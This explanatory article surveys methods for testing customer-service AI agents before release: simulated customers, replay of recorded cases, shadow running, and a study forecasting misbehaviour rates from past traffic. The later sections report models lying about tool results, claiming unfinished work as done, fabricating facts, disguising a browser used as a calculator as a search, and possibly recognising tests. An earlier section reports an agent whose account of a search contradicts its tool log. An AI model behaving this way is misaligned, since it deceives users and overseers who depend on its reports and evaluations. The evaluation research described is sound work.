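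The procedure did much worse with similar agents. When two agents' success rates were within ten points of each other, the grader ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with fewer than 1% of pairs that were further apart. The uncertainty around the 31% is wide (12 to 50%), but the shop will usually be comparing similar agents, since most new versions are the old one with a revised prompt. The benchmark also scored simulated conversations, so the 0.94 shows that a grader can replace a database check, but not that simulated customers can replace real ones.

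Some evidence on real users comes from work outside customer service. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started from 351 sessions in which people had built websites, games and other products with an agent's help. They compared six simulators on how well they reproduced users' behaviour and how well they recovered the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions. The simulator that ranked agents best was not the one that behaved most like the users. The researchers also sabotaged a simulator in ten ways and tested whether the evaluation methods of three earlier studies could detect the changes. Each method caught only five or six, and all three missed a simulated user that was more lenient with one particular agent, which is the kind of error that puts two versions in the wrong order.

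### Four versions at Nubank

The most direct test for a customer-service agent comes from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) studied four deployed versions of an agent that helps customers with bank card delivery. For each version, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones with Snowglobe, a commercial simulator that also imitates the agent's tools. A language model then applied the same five pass-or-fail checks to every conversation. The researchers repeated the test with a plain simulator made of two prompted models, one for the customer and one for the tools.

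| Version | Checks failed, real | Checks failed, Snowglobe | Snowglobe's error (points) | Checks failed, plain simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | −7.7 | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | +11.9 | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | −2.5 | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | +0.6 | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but swapped the two in the middle. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. The plain simulator ranked the best version last and had a correlation of −0.09, so the quality of the simulator mattered a great deal.

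However, four versions is a very small sample. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of 0.74 or higher would still occur 13% of the time. Of the 24 possible orders of four versions, four are at least as close to the true order as Snowglobe's.

Simulation was also unreliable for measuring how much the versions differed. Version 2's failure rate was 2.9 points higher than version 1's in real conversations, but 22.5 points higher in simulation. Version 3 did 4.5 points better than version 1 in real conversations, but the two were practically tied in simulation. The simulation error ranged from −7.7 to +11.9 points, so Nubank could not correct the scores by adding a fixed amount. The same language model graded both sets of conversations, so any mistakes it made in both could have raised the correlation. Simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words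 per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

Alcobaça and colleagues then used simulation to develop a broader card-management agent. They measured how often each version handed customers to staff unnecessarily. The starting version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did worse, and a fourth did better, at 16.0%. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person (the self-service rate) was 4.90 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old card-delivery agent. The customer recommendation score rose by 36.69 points.

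Next, they screened 29 configurations of freely available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one to replace the agent's model. After they worked further on its prompt, self-service rose by 8.82 points in a live test, and the recommendation score did not change significantly.

Both live results are precise and valuable to Nubank, but they compare agents and do not show whether simulation helped to find the better one. To test that, Nubank would have needed a second team that worked without simulation, or a live test of the candidates that simulation rejected. The first live test compared the new agent with the old one, whereas the simulation compared versions of the new agent. Self-service is also an incomplete measure for refunds, since an agent that pays every claim would score very well on it.

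The claim that simulation made development 4.8 times faster has a similar problem, because it compares two different projects, and the later one started with the earlier one's prompts and tools. Nubank took 212 days to produce ten versions of the card-delivery agent (21.2 days per version) and 22 days to produce five versions of its successor (4.4 days per version). Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and most of the others work for Nubank, which built the agents.

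The study mostly presents simulation as a way to decide which candidates to test live, and its results do support that narrower claim. Simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before any customer encountered them, and a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes.

### When a change affects what customers do

Even if the shop tunes its simulator until the results match last quarter's conversations, the simulator may still mispredict the effect of a new version. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a different kind of simulator, a program that a language model writes to imitate a business process. The usual test of such a program is whether it reproduces past records.

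In the records of one loan process, every applicant took one day to fill in a form. A generated program used one day for everybody instead of the recorded times, and it reproduced the history perfectly. When the researchers tested a case in which an applicant finished in one second, the program's result was a full day late. Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to such what-if questions, about 4.4% of their answers, and 207 of these came from programs that had passed a check against the recorded history. Most of the 277 errors involved changes to the probability of a case taking a particular route, which had never varied in the records.

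Nearly all of the 207 came from one of the three program-writing systems in the study, and another made no errors, so the fault is avoidable. The figures describe loan queues and factories and do not measure how often simulated customers go wrong. But the reasoning also applies to simulated customers, because past data cannot be used to test how a simulator responds to changes in something that never varied in that data.

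For example, suppose every earlier version of the refund agent paid without asking for a photograph, and the new version asks for one. The old conversations don't show how customers react to that request. A simulated customer who never walks away will send the photograph or keep talking. Some real customers will abandon valid claims, and the shop's accounts will show fewer refunds, as if the agent had become better at refusing false claims.

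Customers may also change what they ask for as they get used to a new system. If word spreads that the shop pays within a minute, it will probably receive more doubtful claims. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proves that such shifts can make a comparison on a fixed set of requests rank two models differently from a live test. The rankings are guaranteed to agree only if the shifts meet a certain condition, and the fixed set does not contain the information about the shifts needed to check it.

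Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that an offline test may agree well with human judgement and still be no guide to which changes to release. To be a guide, the differences it finds between versions must predict the differences in live use, across many changes of the same kind. Schultzberg checked this on 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline tests by a news site. The relationship between offline and live differences was so weak that, under his decision rule, all 183 required a live test. Choosing headlines is very different from handling refunds, but no comparable record exists for customer-service agents, and Nubank's four versions are too few to provide one.

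### Checking the simulator against real conversations

Simulation is most useful to the shop for finding faults. If the simulated agent pays twice after a lost confirmation, the shop needs to fix that, even if real customers would rarely trigger it. The shop can also use simulation to reject a version that does much worse than the current one, and to narrow a long list of candidates to a few worth testing live. It should not use simulation to choose between two versions that perform similarly, or quote a simulated success rate as the rate customers will experience.

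Even these uses require a reasonably good simulator, as the failure of Nubank's plain simulator shows. The shop can start checking its simulator before launch. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a subset of the simulated tasks that includes both easy and hard cases. If four people played the customer in each of the shop's 13 scenarios, it would have 52 conversations to compare with the simulated ones. The players should include people who write little, make spelling mistakes or use different dialects. Those playing dishonest customers should have a reason to lie convincingly, such as a small bonus for getting the refund.

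Once a version is live, the shop can check the simulation against real conversations. A program can count how many messages customers send, how many customers give an order number at the start, and how many leave before the end, but staff have to judge whether the agent's decisions were right. Reviewing 500 requests would take 50 hours and cost $2,000, and would turn up about 15 wrong decisions if the error rate is 3%. That is too few to measure the simulator's error precisely, but enough to show whether the agent fails for the same reasons in simulation and in real use. The shop should compare the results separately for each type of request, because an overestimate for one type can cancel out an underestimate for another in the average.

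The shop should also check that the simulator responds to changes. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues alter one input at a time and check whether the output changes as the rules require. The shop could have the agent ask for one photograph, and then for three photographs and a receipt. If every simulated customer complies both times, the simulator cannot predict the effect of asking for more evidence. A simulator that passes this test may still get the size of the reaction wrong.

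The best evidence would be a record of predictions compared with live results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluator for conversational assistants that its developers froze and then tested on later live experiments, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. *SimGym* (2026) compares simulated and real shoppers on two versions of an online shop to test whether the simulation gets the direction and size of the difference right. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison across 55 past experiments with recommendation systems. The refund shop will have far fewer experiments, but even ten would be informative, because a simulator that made random predictions would get the direction right in nine or more of them only about 1% of the time.

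If the shop tests live only the versions that simulation approves, it will never learn which good versions simulation rejected. Schultzberg argues that only randomised audits can reveal such errors, which here means testing some rejected versions live. The shop could limit these tests to a small share of requests and have staff approve each payment. It should also rerun the current version alongside every new one, using the same simulator, because changing the model that plays the customer can by itself shift the score by several points.

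## Replaying recorded cases to test a change

After a month in service, the refund workflow will have handled 10,000 real requests, and the shop can use the records to test its next version. Real customers wrote these messages, so the test doesn't rely on simulated customers, who may be too polite or patient. Before the first launch, the shop can test the workflow on requests that staff handled, though those records contain no tool calls by an agent. However, the records show only how customers and tools responded to whoever handled the case at the time.

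### Four meanings of replay

Engineers use "replay" for several different tests. In an exact replay, software returns every recorded model output and tool result in order, so the run comes out as it did before. A partial replay changes one part of the workflow, such as the prompt, the model or the code around the payment tool, and uses recorded results for the rest. A live re-run sends an old request through the workflow with real tools, which may now give different answers. In shadow running, the new version receives each request as it arrives, alongside the version in service, and the shop blocks the new version's replies and payments.

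| Test | Held fixed | What varies | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | All model outputs and tool results | At most the code that connects the steps | What happened in this case |
| Partial replay | The request and the recorded results | The changed prompt, model or code | Whether the change fixes this case or breaks it |
| Live re-run | The request | Model outputs, tool results, stored data | What the workflow would do with this request today |
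| Shadow running | The version under test | Requests and data, as they arrive | What the new version would do with current traffic |

A tool's labels are a poor guide to which test it performs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents with an "exact" mode that runs the agent again on the same model and environment. In a second *NovaFabric* report (2026), published a month later, the "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether a case meets the conditions for an exact rerun. A buyer should ask which parts of a replay run again and which come from the record.

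### What to record

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists what a replay has to specify: the case, the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser that extracts a decision from the model's text, the stopping rule and the state of the data. Each attempt also needs its own entry recording every call, its arguments, its result and any error, so that a failure stays on record even if a retry succeeds.

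Records can easily mislead, as the study's own logs did. They listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had omitted that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the parser found no decision in the text, it filled in a standard one, and the logs do not show which decisions came from the model. For cases where the decision changed between runs, the software had rewritten the logs with empty tool results, which removed the evidence needed to explain the change.

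The agent's account of its actions is not enough either. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) give the example of an agent that reports a search in Montreal when its tool call named Ashburn. They therefore log tool calls with separate software that the agent cannot alter, and afterwards compare the log with the agent's account.

For the kettle, the record should hold the message and photo, the agent's instructions, the model version, the refund policy then in force, the order as the agent saw it, and the date. If the policy allows 30 days for a claim and the replayed code reads today's date, a valid claim from last quarter will look late. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) states that, in general, a recorded step replays faithfully only if its output depends only on the recorded input. A step that reads a clock or a database doesn't meet that condition.

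### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

Even at a temperature of zero, the other requests in a batch can shift the model's scores. In *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), a conference talk, Chawla and Koul attribute this partly to rounding, because computers round after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. They say the graphics chip itself is not the cause, since it gives identical results every time when it runs the same multiplication alone. Some models also route each token to one of several subnetworks with limited capacity. When other customers' tokens fill a subnetwork, the model sends the overflow elsewhere.

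Khatchadourian measured the effect on decisions by having agents triage 50 invented compliance alerts, each of which they had to escalate, dismiss or investigate. GPT-OSS 20B, run locally at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed, gave the same decision in all eight runs on 86% of the cases. Gemini Flash, also at a temperature of zero, gave the same decision in all three runs on 68%. Qwen 2.5 7B's decisions never varied. These are older models, but the variation matters for any replay that compares one new run with one old one. If a version gives its usual decision in nine runs out of ten, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Replaying 1,000 such cases without changing anything would produce about 180 apparent changes. The shop should therefore replay the current version as well, and count how often its decisions differ from the recorded ones.

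The shop also has to decide what counts as a difference. On a second set of tasks, about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. The change in order is often harmless, since two lookups can happen in either order. In one case, though, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative trade price, but only one also called the tool that alerts a person. Comparing only the final decisions would have missed that. For refunds, the shop should compare at least the amount, the order number, whether a lookup came before the payment, and whether the case reached the staff queue.

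### Personal data and side effects

A useful record of a refund contains personal data, such as the customer's name, address and purchase history, and perhaps a photo of their kitchen. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) note in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* that capturing the full content of production traffic generally requires users' explicit consent. They instead used recordings of agents working on public test tasks.

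Chronicle removes sensitive values before it writes a record and keeps the structure that tests rely on. If the shop replaces a customer's email address with one code in the message and another in the order record, the replayed lookup will find no match. After repairs to its rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted passwords and keys in a test and left nine harmless look-alikes unchanged. Free text, such as a customer's explanation of why she was in hospital when the kettle arrived, is harder to redact because it lacks the recognisable format of a password. The shop should limit who can read the records and how long it keeps them, and be able to delete one customer's cases from the test set.

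Replaying a case can also repeat the original action. NovaFabric sorts tools into six classes: no effect, read-only, writes that are safe to repeat, writes that are not, effects on outside systems, and unknown. If a tool's class exceeds what the operator has allowed, a stand-in reports the call without carrying it out. This protection mattered because the "mocked" mode in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation replaced only the model. Across ten scenarios, it made no live model calls but still sent tool calls to live systems, and only two of the ten workloads finished. The later release serves recorded results for many tools, but it still reports network connections during a replay without blocking them, and the second report contains no new experiments. The safest course for the shop is to keep the payment system's credentials out of the replay environment, so that a mistake in the replay software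 cannot send money.

### When the new version leaves the record

Suppose a customer has bought two kettles and writes that "the kettle" arrived with a cracked lid. The old version looked up the more recent order, for $60, and paid. The new version looks up the earlier order, which may well be right, for instance if the message mentions a colour that only the earlier kettle came in. But the old version never made that lookup, so the record doesn't contain its result.

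Even an unchanged agent often calls different tools when it repeats a task. Gretz and colleagues had agents repeat 40 hardware-design tasks and 40 security tasks live, and compared the tools called at each turn with those in the original run. The overlap was only 0.20 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. In their replays it was 0.87 to 0.90, mainly because the software forced the model to call the recorded tool wherever it could. That is reasonable for putting a realistic load on servers, but it hides which tools the model would have called. Refund runs are much shorter and should diverge less. Still, if each of five calls has a 90% chance of matching the record, independently of the others, only 59% of replays will reach the end without diverging.

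One response is to stop the replay and flag the case. The later version of NovaFabric does this by default when a call has no recorded result or when the new run leaves a recorded result unused. This keeps invented data out of the test, but the missing cases make the score hard to interpret. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 requests, of which 900 finish, with 18 wrong decisions in total, and 100 stop early. The error rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if the new version would have handled all 100 correctly, to 11.8%, if it would have handled them all wrongly. The shop can't assume that the 100 resemble the rest, because they are the cases in which the new version behaved differently from the recorded run.

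Another response is to imitate the missing result. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, built a simulator from recorded calls to 993 real tools in order to train an agent. If a new call is identical to a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded result. If it is merely similar, a language model chooses between returning a recorded result, writing a new one based on the closest recordings, and refusing with an error. Over 124,765 calls, the outcomes were:

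| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Identical call, recorded result returned | 33.1% |
| Model judged the call equivalent, recorded result returned | 18.4% |
| Model wrote a new result | 13.8% |
| Model refused, agent saw an error | 34.7% |

Even with a large store of recordings, nearly half the calls got either an invented answer or an error. The errors can also mislead a tester, because an agent that makes a sensible call missing from the recordings appears to have made a mistake. Lu and colleagues argue that this is uncommon, since 66.8% of calls in failed runs differed substantially from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. But that pattern would also appear if the errors caused some of the failures.

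The larger obstacle for the shop is that they kept only tools that have no memory between calls and require no user login, which rules out order databases and payment systems. A simulator can plausibly imitate a weather report in another format, but it has no access to the contents of the customer's other order, which determine whether the refund is right.

The shop could instead send the lookup to the real system with read-only access, but the data may have changed since the original request. The old version paid $60 for the kettle, so the order record now shows a refund. A new version that checks for earlier refunds will find it and reject a valid claim in the replay. To prevent this, the shop needs a copy of the database from the time of the request, or a database that can be queried as of a past date. If the workflow reads the order again after paying, the shop also needs a sandboxed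 copy that records the test payment.

For refunds, the best combination is probably to answer lookups from a dated copy and to stop and flag everything else. The shop can make this easier by saving more data with each case than the old version requested. Storing all of the customer's orders and past refunds would have settled the question of the two kettles.

None of these methods helps when the new version says something different to the customer, such as a request for a photo, because the record contains no reply to it. The shop can judge whether the request was reasonable, but then has to end the replay or continue it with a simulated customer.

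### Chronicle: turning a failure into a test

Partial replay works best when the change is small and the case is a known failure. Chronicle, which Chawla and Koul built for this purpose, makes a record each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route. It stores each step's input, output and details such as the model version, and numbers the steps in order. The developer then picks which steps run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded outputs for the rest, a method Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay.

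One example comes from share trading. A user asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the model reads the figure as a number of shares. The tool sells 1,000 shares at $190 each, for a total of $190,000, and reports success. The developer adds a check to the trading tool that blocks oversized orders. To test it, Chronicle replays the model's original bad instruction from the record and runs the new tool on it. The test passes if the tool refuses the order. Rerunning the whole agent would be a poor test, because the model might read the request correctly this time and never trigger the check.

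Chronicle also stops the replay with an error if the new code calls a recorded step more or fewer times than before. This check does not detect a change in the order of calls if their number stays the same. As described, Chronicle matches a call to its record by name and position, not by its arguments. If a new version looked up the other kettle order once, it would therefore receive the first order's record, and the count would still match.

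Chawla and Koul tested the method on six failures: a refund whose amount came from the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, the share sale, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file. Each agent had three steps, a model call, a tool call and another model call. The results were:

- Exact replay gave identical runs in all 20 repetitions, with no model calls.
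- Cut-point tests failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a harmless edit, in all six cases.
- They also tolerated 30 unrelated changes of wording.
- A comparison method that served every step from the record failed the faulty tool, the repair and the harmless edit alike, because it never ran the tool.

A further experiment used mutants, which are copies of the repaired tools with one small deliberate change, such as a different number or a reversed comparison. A good test should fail when a mutant behaves wrongly. Cut-point tests caught 51 of 192 mutants. Of the 141 they missed, 31 changed only details such as a status label, which the tests were designed to ignore. The other 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. None of the missed mutants allowed the recorded unsafe action.

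Those 110 are the more important result for the shop. Suppose the recorded failure was a refund of $50,000 and the repair caps refunds at $200. If a programmer later changes the cap to $2,000 by mistake, the test will still pass, because $50,000 is still over the cap. One recording tests only one amount, so the shop also needs the boundary cases from its simulation set.

Six cases are weak evidence of how often the method would work elsewhere. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, the repairs and the tests together, and say that the results validate the mechanism and do not measure fault detection in general. Even if the six had been a random sample of real incidents, a method that worked on only 61% of incidents would succeed on all six about one time in twenty. The 20 identical repetitions are even weaker evidence because simple programs replaced the models and every output came from the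 record. Chronicle also cannot yet reproduce an error recorded at a step it replaces. If the payment tool reported a timeout as an error, the shop could not use Chronicle to replay a lost confirmation, one of the failures the shop most needs to test.

The method is fast, however. Recording adds about 23 microseconds to each step, and one pass through the six tests takes less than four milliseconds. A team could add a test after every serious incident and run the whole collection on every code change.

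### Old investigations under a new model

Cut-point tests like these check the code around the model, but the shop's 300 wrong decisions a month come from the model's judgement. To test a new prompt or model, the shop has to run the model live and give it the recorded tool results. Vispute and Kadam call this mock replay.

Vispute and Kadam's example is an agent at Oracle that investigates faults in computer systems. The agent received a ticket about applications that could not connect to a database. It found that address lookups worked, then that one of three machines was not accepting connections. It changed its plan and traced the fault to that machine running out of memory. In a mock replay, a newer model receives the same tool results, and the software compares the two models' conclusions at each step and their final verdicts. Vispute and Kadam plan to replay 50 past incidents with a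 different prompt and measure how often the verdicts agree and how far they rest on the same evidence. They have not yet reported results.

If the old model misread a case, a new model that agrees with it has repeated the error. The reasons in the record are also the agent's own account, which Vispute and Kadam acknowledge may have been constructed afterwards. The shop therefore needs cases for which staff have decided the right outcome.

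Suppose staff have reviewed 500 past requests and found 15 wrong decisions. The new version corrects nine of them but gets four others wrong that the old version had right, which leaves ten errors. Both versions handled the same requests, so an easier mix of cases cannot explain the improvement, but chance could. If the two versions were equally good, at least nine of the 13 changes would favour the new one about 13% of the time. Whether or not the total improves, staff can read the new errors to see what the change broke. OpenAI has studied whether replay can also forecast how often a version will fail after launch.

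### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version reads the order database at the time of the request, so the shop doesn't need a saved copy from an earlier date. The test also includes new products and new kinds of complaint as soon as customers raise them.

The two versions can still interfere with each other. If the current version refunds the kettle before the new one looks up the order, the new version will see that refund and refuse to issue another. The shop therefore has to give both versions the same view of the order. When the new version tries to issue a refund, it also needs a realistic confirmation, or it will respond as if the payment had failed. The customer is replying to the current version, so once the new version would have said something different, the customer's next message no longer answers it. This makes the comparison most reliable for the first decision.

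Someone still has to find the errors in the logs that shadow running produces. Reviewers can start with the requests where the two versions disagree. If those are 5% of 10,000 requests, the review takes 50 hours and costs $2,000 a month. It will miss every case where both versions make the same mistake, such as applying the shop's own return policy to another seller's goods, so the shop should also review a random sample of cases where they agree.

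Tuan and Sanyal describe an example of this problem in sanctions screening at a Vietnamese bank, though the report is their own and unverified. They say a simulation check exposed the faulty name rule, which suggests that the shadow logs alone had not revealed it.

### Which cases the records contain

Replay works best for failures the shop already knows about and for the requests it receives every day. A damaged item with a photo, a late parcel or a repeat claim will appear in the records many times, in customers' own words, so replay will quickly show if a new version starts to get them wrong. Recordings can also expose faults that don't appear with made-up traffic. Gretz and colleagues tuned a system for serving language models on public recordings, then tested it on recordings from their own models. On these, the system handled only about half as many simultaneous sessions before performance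 fell. The new recordings also showed that it was sending most of the work to a few machines, because every session began with the same long text.

A month of records may miss rare cases, such as a database outage or a customer who tries to trick the agent. The records also reflect the limits of the old workflow. Requests of $200 or more always went to staff, so if the shop wants to raise the limit to $300, it has no agent runs to replay for the added requests. It would have to start from the staff's cases.

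The records will contain no cases about goods from other sellers until the first customer complains about one, and no examples of tricks that customers invent after the launch. Old records also cannot show how customers will adapt to the new version. Shadow running cannot show this either, since customers never see the new version's replies. The shop will learn how they react only when it lets the new version answer some of them, which is one reason to release it gradually.

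## Resampling past traffic to forecast failure rates

Replay can show whether a new version gets particular cases right. OpenAI uses it for a harder task, forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation, but it is a form of replay because the user's messages come from real conversations.

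### How the forecast works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model in service. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each of these openings.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and record the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
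5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

Let *r*(X→Y) be the rate of some misbehaviour when model X replies to openings from model Y's traffic, and *r*(X) the rate when X is in service. The forecast is simply

*r*(X) ≈ *r*(X→Y)

Because the test stops after one reply, it never needs a customer response that isn't in the record. But it can't detect problems that build up over several replies from the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

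Resampling past traffic differs from most safety testing because it selects cases at random. Testing a model on difficult prompts shows how well it handles them, but not how often they occur. If a shop tests its agent on 100 of its most contested refunds and the agent gets 20 wrong, the shop still doesn't know the agent's monthly error rate.

### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and, for technical reasons, every conversation with a file attached, such as a refund claim with a photo of a cracked lid.

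They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing tool call results or claiming to have finished work it had not done. GPT-5 graded every reply. For the nine conduct categories, it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

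For GPT-5.4, the team filed its forecasts in a public registry before release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which are difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the content categories. The other method assumed that each rate would be the same as in the previous version.

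### Whether a rate will rise or fall

Both methods cover 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with a change of at least that size.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. The models passed every extremism prompt in that test, so it couldn't show which model was worse and predicted no change. The real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, then fell, then rose again.

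Developers can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results without that filter are a fairer guide to what they could expect at the time of the decision. Without it, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%), a much smaller advantage than with the filter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% but does not compare the simulation with the last version's rates.

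### How close the forecast rates came

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because the relative frequency of different misbehaviours changes little between releases. For the 20 rates published for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.87 for the rates of the previous version, GPT-5.2.

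Some of these forecasts were very good and others very bad:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

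In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall in this behavior, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The method did best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled between versions and the forecast was accurate to within 5%.

To compare the methods formally, the team scored each forecast *p* against the number of flagged replies *K* in a sample of *N*:

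*L*(*p*) = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The score is lowest when *p* equals the observed share *K*/*N*, and it rises as the outcome becomes less likely under the forecast. The simulation scored better than the previous version's rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether the simulation was better overall gave a p-value of 0.66, which provides no evidence that it was.

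This result is sensitive to a few common behaviours. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have a better average than the old rates. Fabricated facts also affected an earlier analysis, because the team had registered the old rate for them as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The mistake favoured the simulation, and the team corrected it and reported the less favourable figure.

The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

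The simulation was most useful for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially between versions. Its forecast was closer than the previous version's rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less, with error measured as the ratio between forecast and actual rates. A team that has only revised the prompt will usually see the smaller changes, so it should use the previous version's error rate as its default forecast unless the replay shows a large difference.

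OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, with half off by more, and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. If the shop forecast 3% and was off by a factor of 1.5, the true rate would be 2% or 4.5%, and it would lose $16,000 or $36,000 a month.

The forecasts and outcomes also came from the same graders. A grader that mistakes harmless jokes for harassment will do so before and after release, so the two rates will still agree. The study therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. For the shop, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions would add 194 false errors a month to the 300 real ones.

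### Unfaithful environment or changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the live one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, the team ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own traffic after release. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

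With the model fixed, the first factor covers a change in traffic alone, and the second covers a change in environment alone. The factors can cancel, so a forecast will look perfect if the change in traffic doubles it and the change in environment halves it.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test ran the model on different software from that in live use, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its test environment but can't control what users ask.

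The period the traffic comes from still matters. Rates often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during that time could explain part of this. The team drew openings from a long period and later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better. The shop should avoid using July's requests to forecast errors in December, when it sells more gifts and receives more claims from people who did not place the order.

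The shop can check the replay environment before launching a new version. It replays recent requests through the version already in service and compares the resulting error rate with the known live rate. If staff estimate from their reviews that the live rate is 3% and the replay gives 6%, the shop should fix the replay before using it to judge a new version.

### Searching for new misbehaviour

The graders can detect only behaviours that somebody has already described, so the third step of the method is an automated audit that looks for new ones. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, when nobody was looking for it. The team later ran the audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before release.

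This is one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in that period's ChatGPT traffic, so the audit could not be tested on another case. OpenAI says its experiments could measure rates down to about one in 200,000 replies, and it recommends separate tests for rarer and more serious failures.

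### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model might behave better when it believes it is being checked, and the test would then understate the risk. To measure this awareness, Williams and colleagues gave complete trajectories from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test.

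| Source of the trajectories | Share judged to be tests |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.1% |

The giveaways in the conventional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the mistakes on real traffic involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

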